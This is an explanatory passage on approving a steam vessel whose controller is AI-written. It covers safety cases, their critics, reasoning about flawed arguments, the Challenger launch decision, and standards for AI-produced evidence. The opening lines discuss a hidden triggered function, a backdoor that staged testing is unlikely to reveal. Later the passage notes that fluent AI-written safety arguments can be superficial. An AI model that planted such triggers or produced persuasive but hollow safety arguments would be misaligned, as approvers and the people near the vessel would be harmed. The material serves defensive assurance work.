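A staged startup is least likely to reveal a flaw that responds to one particular input. In a month of commissioning, the vessel's controller would take about 2.6 million pressure readings, far too few to have much chance of setting off a hidden function with a 64-bit trigger. The measured peaks would stay within their bands even if the flaw were present, so the approver still has to rely on the chip's proof and the guard for this kind of flaw.

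## Deciding whether to switch on

After the 7 bar step, the person approving the vessel has reports from all the earlier checks and must decide whether it may run at its full working pressure. Reading the reports one at a time is a poor way to decide, because each relies on assumptions that another is supposed to support.

### Joining the checks into one argument

An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, links the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

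The argument starts with a claim precise enough that it could be false. For example, the claim might be that the vessel, in its present room, with yearly inspections and at pressures up to 10.5 bar, has less than a one in 100,000 chance of bursting in a year. The writer then divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What a reviewer might doubt |
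|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers every way the vessel could burst | Hazard analysis by people with different backgrounds | A danger that none of them has met |
| The controller switches the heater off in time | Formal proof, with measured heating rates and delays | One of the measured numbers |
| The chip carries out the code correctly | Years of use elsewhere, unusual test programs | A function that no test triggered |
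| The hot wall holds 13 bar | Burst tests, steel samples, cold-water test at 16 bar | Variation between welds |
| The guard and relief valve work if the controller fails | 3,000 test trips, measured steam flow | One cause that disables both |
| The vessel behaves as predicted | Start-up results at 2, 4 and 7 bar | The step to 9.4 bar, which is new |

Laying out the argument this way shows the approver what depends on what. A hidden function in the chip would defeat the third claim and make the second useless, but the guard would still cut the heater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one wherever possible. Here they can't do that without the first claim, because the other five could all be true and the vessel could still burst for a reason nobody had listed.

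### How reviewers attack a case

Reviewers can show that a claim is false, for example by heating a spare vessel from the same batch and bursting it at 12 bar. They can also show that the evidence doesn't support it. If the engineers ran the 3,000 trips on a different model of pressure switch, the installed switch may still be reliable, but the trips don't show that it is.

A useful test of any piece of evidence is how likely it would have been if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of this,

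(a − b) ÷ (a + b),

where a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a wall that is strong enough passes the cold-water test 95% of the time and a weak one passes 5% of the time. The measure is then 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. A month of normal running scores almost exactly 0 as evidence against a hidden function with a 64-bit trigger, because the month would look the same either way. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula, but an approver can ask the question without them.

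Hawkins gives five ways to answer a challenge. Suppose a reviewer points out that limescale could block the narrow pipe leading to the guard's pressure switch. The engineers might show that the local water is too soft for this to happen, or fit a wider pipe. They might bring evidence from similar pipes in old boilers, require monthly cleaning, or add an instrument that detects a blockage. If they dismiss the objection, they should record their reasons and the assumptions behind them, as *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends, so that later reviewers can reopen the question if, say, the town changes its water supply.

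### Whether a case mostly persuades its authors

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, is the best-known critic of this approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons that it is. Leveson (2014) adds in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that reviewers have the same bias.

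Critics of safety cases usually cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, so supporters of safety cases cite the review too.

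Supporters mostly accept the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call it credible. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate Britain's offshore oil industry after Piper Alpha, answers in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the remedy is rigorous challenge by a regulator. Hawkins wants the people writing the argument to look for objections each time they add a level to it, before the design is fixed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case, the best available argument that the system is unsafe.

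Neither side has much evidence about what prevents accidents. Leveson points out that civil aviation, with one of the best safety records, relies on detailed rules instead of safety cases. Wilkinson replies that major disasters are too rare for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases, and that rule-writers could never have kept up with offshore technology. Both points apply to the vessel. Engineers have more than a century of rules for boiler walls and relief valves, and the approver should insist on them. An AI-written controller has far less precedent, so it needs an argument for its safety.

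### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose the case includes a calculation in which the controller leaves the heater on once a year, the pressure switch fails to act one time in 1,000, and the relief valve sticks one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance of a burst each year, a tenth of what the claim allows.

That figure is right only if the argument behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that a journal published in 2010, made this point about particle colliders. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

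P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the vessel's argument is flawed, perhaps because limescale can block both the pressure switch and the valve. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of a burst is 1% a year. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

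or about one in 10,000. This is 100 times the calculated risk, and the vessel no longer meets its target. Buying a better valve and reducing the calculated figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Ord and colleagues applied this to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers found a gap in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having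 survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would have been around to notice.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the two extra figures, and Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are out of reach. As a rough guide to the first, they use an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Neither rate comes from work much like a boiler calculation. The second figure, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is even harder to estimate. Changing the guesses for the vessel changes the answer enormously.

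| Chance the argument is flawed | Burst risk if flawed: 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Formal methods for calculating confidence don't solve this. NASA (2016) reviewed several and found little evidence that engineers could trust the results.

Another objection, which is correct, is that a flawed argument does not make a machine dangerous. This is why the formula needs the second figure. When the two researchers corrected the collider argument, their estimate of the risk fell to below one in a trillion per year. A third objection is that every argument might be flawed, so this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks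 cancel out. They also say that adding an independent second argument makes it less likely that all the arguments for the conclusion are flawed.

A second team might reach the same one-in-a-million figure for the vessel from the accident records of similar boilers. If flaws in the two arguments are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is only one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. If 30% of each argument's possible flaws have a shared cause, the total risk is about one in 32,000, which still misses the target.

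The formula is therefore a good guide to what to work on next, but it is not much use for producing a final number. Once the calculated risk is very small, engineers gain more by having someone check the argument than by reducing the figure further.

### Who decides

Several parties usually have a say in the decision. The designer supplies the design and much of the evidence. The operator runs the system and is responsible for it. An independent assessor looks for flaws in the safety case, and should share as few tools and assumptions with the designer as possible. A regulator may have the power to forbid the start. Their roles vary. In Britain's offshore industry, the operating company writes the safety case and the regulator challenges it. For a small steam vessel, the owner might decide after an inspector has approved the pressure parts. An AI can draft documents for any of them, but a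 named person should sign the decision and be able to explain it.

A regulator needs enough capable staff to provide this challenge. Leveson wrote in 2014 that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as offshore rigs, while the United States had around 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She also describes a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. AI designers could leave many more approvers unable to judge the calculations they receive.

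### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be unusually cold, with a forecast of 26 °F (−3 °C). They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints that stiffen in the cold. On the coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53 °F (12 °C), hot gas had blown past some of them and left jet-black soot. The engineers recommended not launching below 53 °F.

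The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the telephone conference that followed. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and one said he was appalled. They had a technical point, as a launch at 75 °F had also left some soot. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, replied that the cold launch had left much more, but he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, which became about half an hour. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its advice. Challenger broke up shortly after lift-off the next day, killing its crew of seven.

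Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol couldn't prove this, and nobody else could have either. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on that launch, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. The Commission criticized NASA for again appearing to want proof that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. An approver can avoid that ambiguity by asking each party for a yes or a no and treating any other answer as a no.

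NASA had formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of the seals, but a project manager had waived the restriction six times in a row. The senior officials with the final say on the launch knew about neither the waivers nor the objections from Thiokol's engineers. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53 °F limit.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) gives a general rule: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people may ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while engineers whom Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011.

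But requiring absolute proof of safety would be just as unreasonable, because nobody can supply that either. One of the NASA officials asked Thiokol whether it wanted to wait until April, and Price concedes that the rule could seem to forbid every launch. The practical answer is to agree on what evidence is needed before anyone is under pressure to start. If engineers have tested the vessel only in a heated room and the heating fails in January, the approver should ask which result shows that the vessel works in the cold, and shouldn't require the technician who raises the problem to prove that it will burst.

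### Rules for AI-written designs and evidence

Rules about AI in safety engineering mostly concern AI that runs inside a machine, such as a car's vision system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they give too little weight to rare events. It recommends that a separate team verify the components with its own data, and that several teams write the requirements independently. It treats good agreement between those teams as an important sign that the requirements are right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

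The report's chapter on safety engineering does not cover the vessel's situation, in which an AI writes an ordinary program and then is not involved in running it. It also does not discuss how far to trust a proof, test report or safety case that an AI wrote. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, includes the use of AI to develop safety functions in its scope, but it provides only guidance, not requirements.

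Older rules about software tools may be more useful. The 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 sorts tools by the harm their errors could do, so it treats a compiler, which can put a fault into the product, differently from a testing tool, which can only miss one. In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. By that logic, an AI that writes the vessel's code needs either strong evidence that it is reliable or a full check of what it produces. A full check is usually more realistic, because companies replace their AI models every few months and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

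Both standards predate today's language models, so an assessor has to work out how they apply to an AI-written safety case. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. *Defeater Cards* warns that superficial arguments already weaken the review of safety cases, and that even numerical measures of confidence can create an illusion of rigour. An approver can also make use of this fluency by having a different AI argue against the safety case, then giving an engineer time to test its best objections.

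### Grounds for refusing or postponing

Publications in several fields give grounds for not starting a system, but most are reasons to wait rather than refuse. The clearest ground for refusal is in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns AI models but uses Bloomfield and Rushby's method. A safety case has failed if there is a significant doubt that nobody can remove or reduce.

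| Ground | Where it comes from | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A serious doubt that nobody can remove or reduce | *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* | A spare vessel bursts at 12 bar when hot, and no one can explain it |
| Conditions outside the tested range | Thiokol's engineers | The room is below freezing |
| A condition with unknown effects | Rockwell, on the ice | Someone has added a new chemical to the water |
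| A restriction still open, or waived without the decision-makers' knowledge | Presidential Commission | The low-water switch has not arrived |
| A known objection that nobody has examined | Bloomfield and Rushby | A technician's note about the relief valve has had no reply |
| A test result that differs from the prediction | Nuclear commissioning guides | The pressure peaked at 8.2 bar in the 7 bar step |

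Some doubts will remain even after a good review. For example, nobody can show in advance that the welds will last 15 years. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such doubts if people have identified and examined them and made a conscious decision about them. The approver could accept the doubt about the welds for one year if an inspector examines the welds within that year, and write the deadline in the signed approval.
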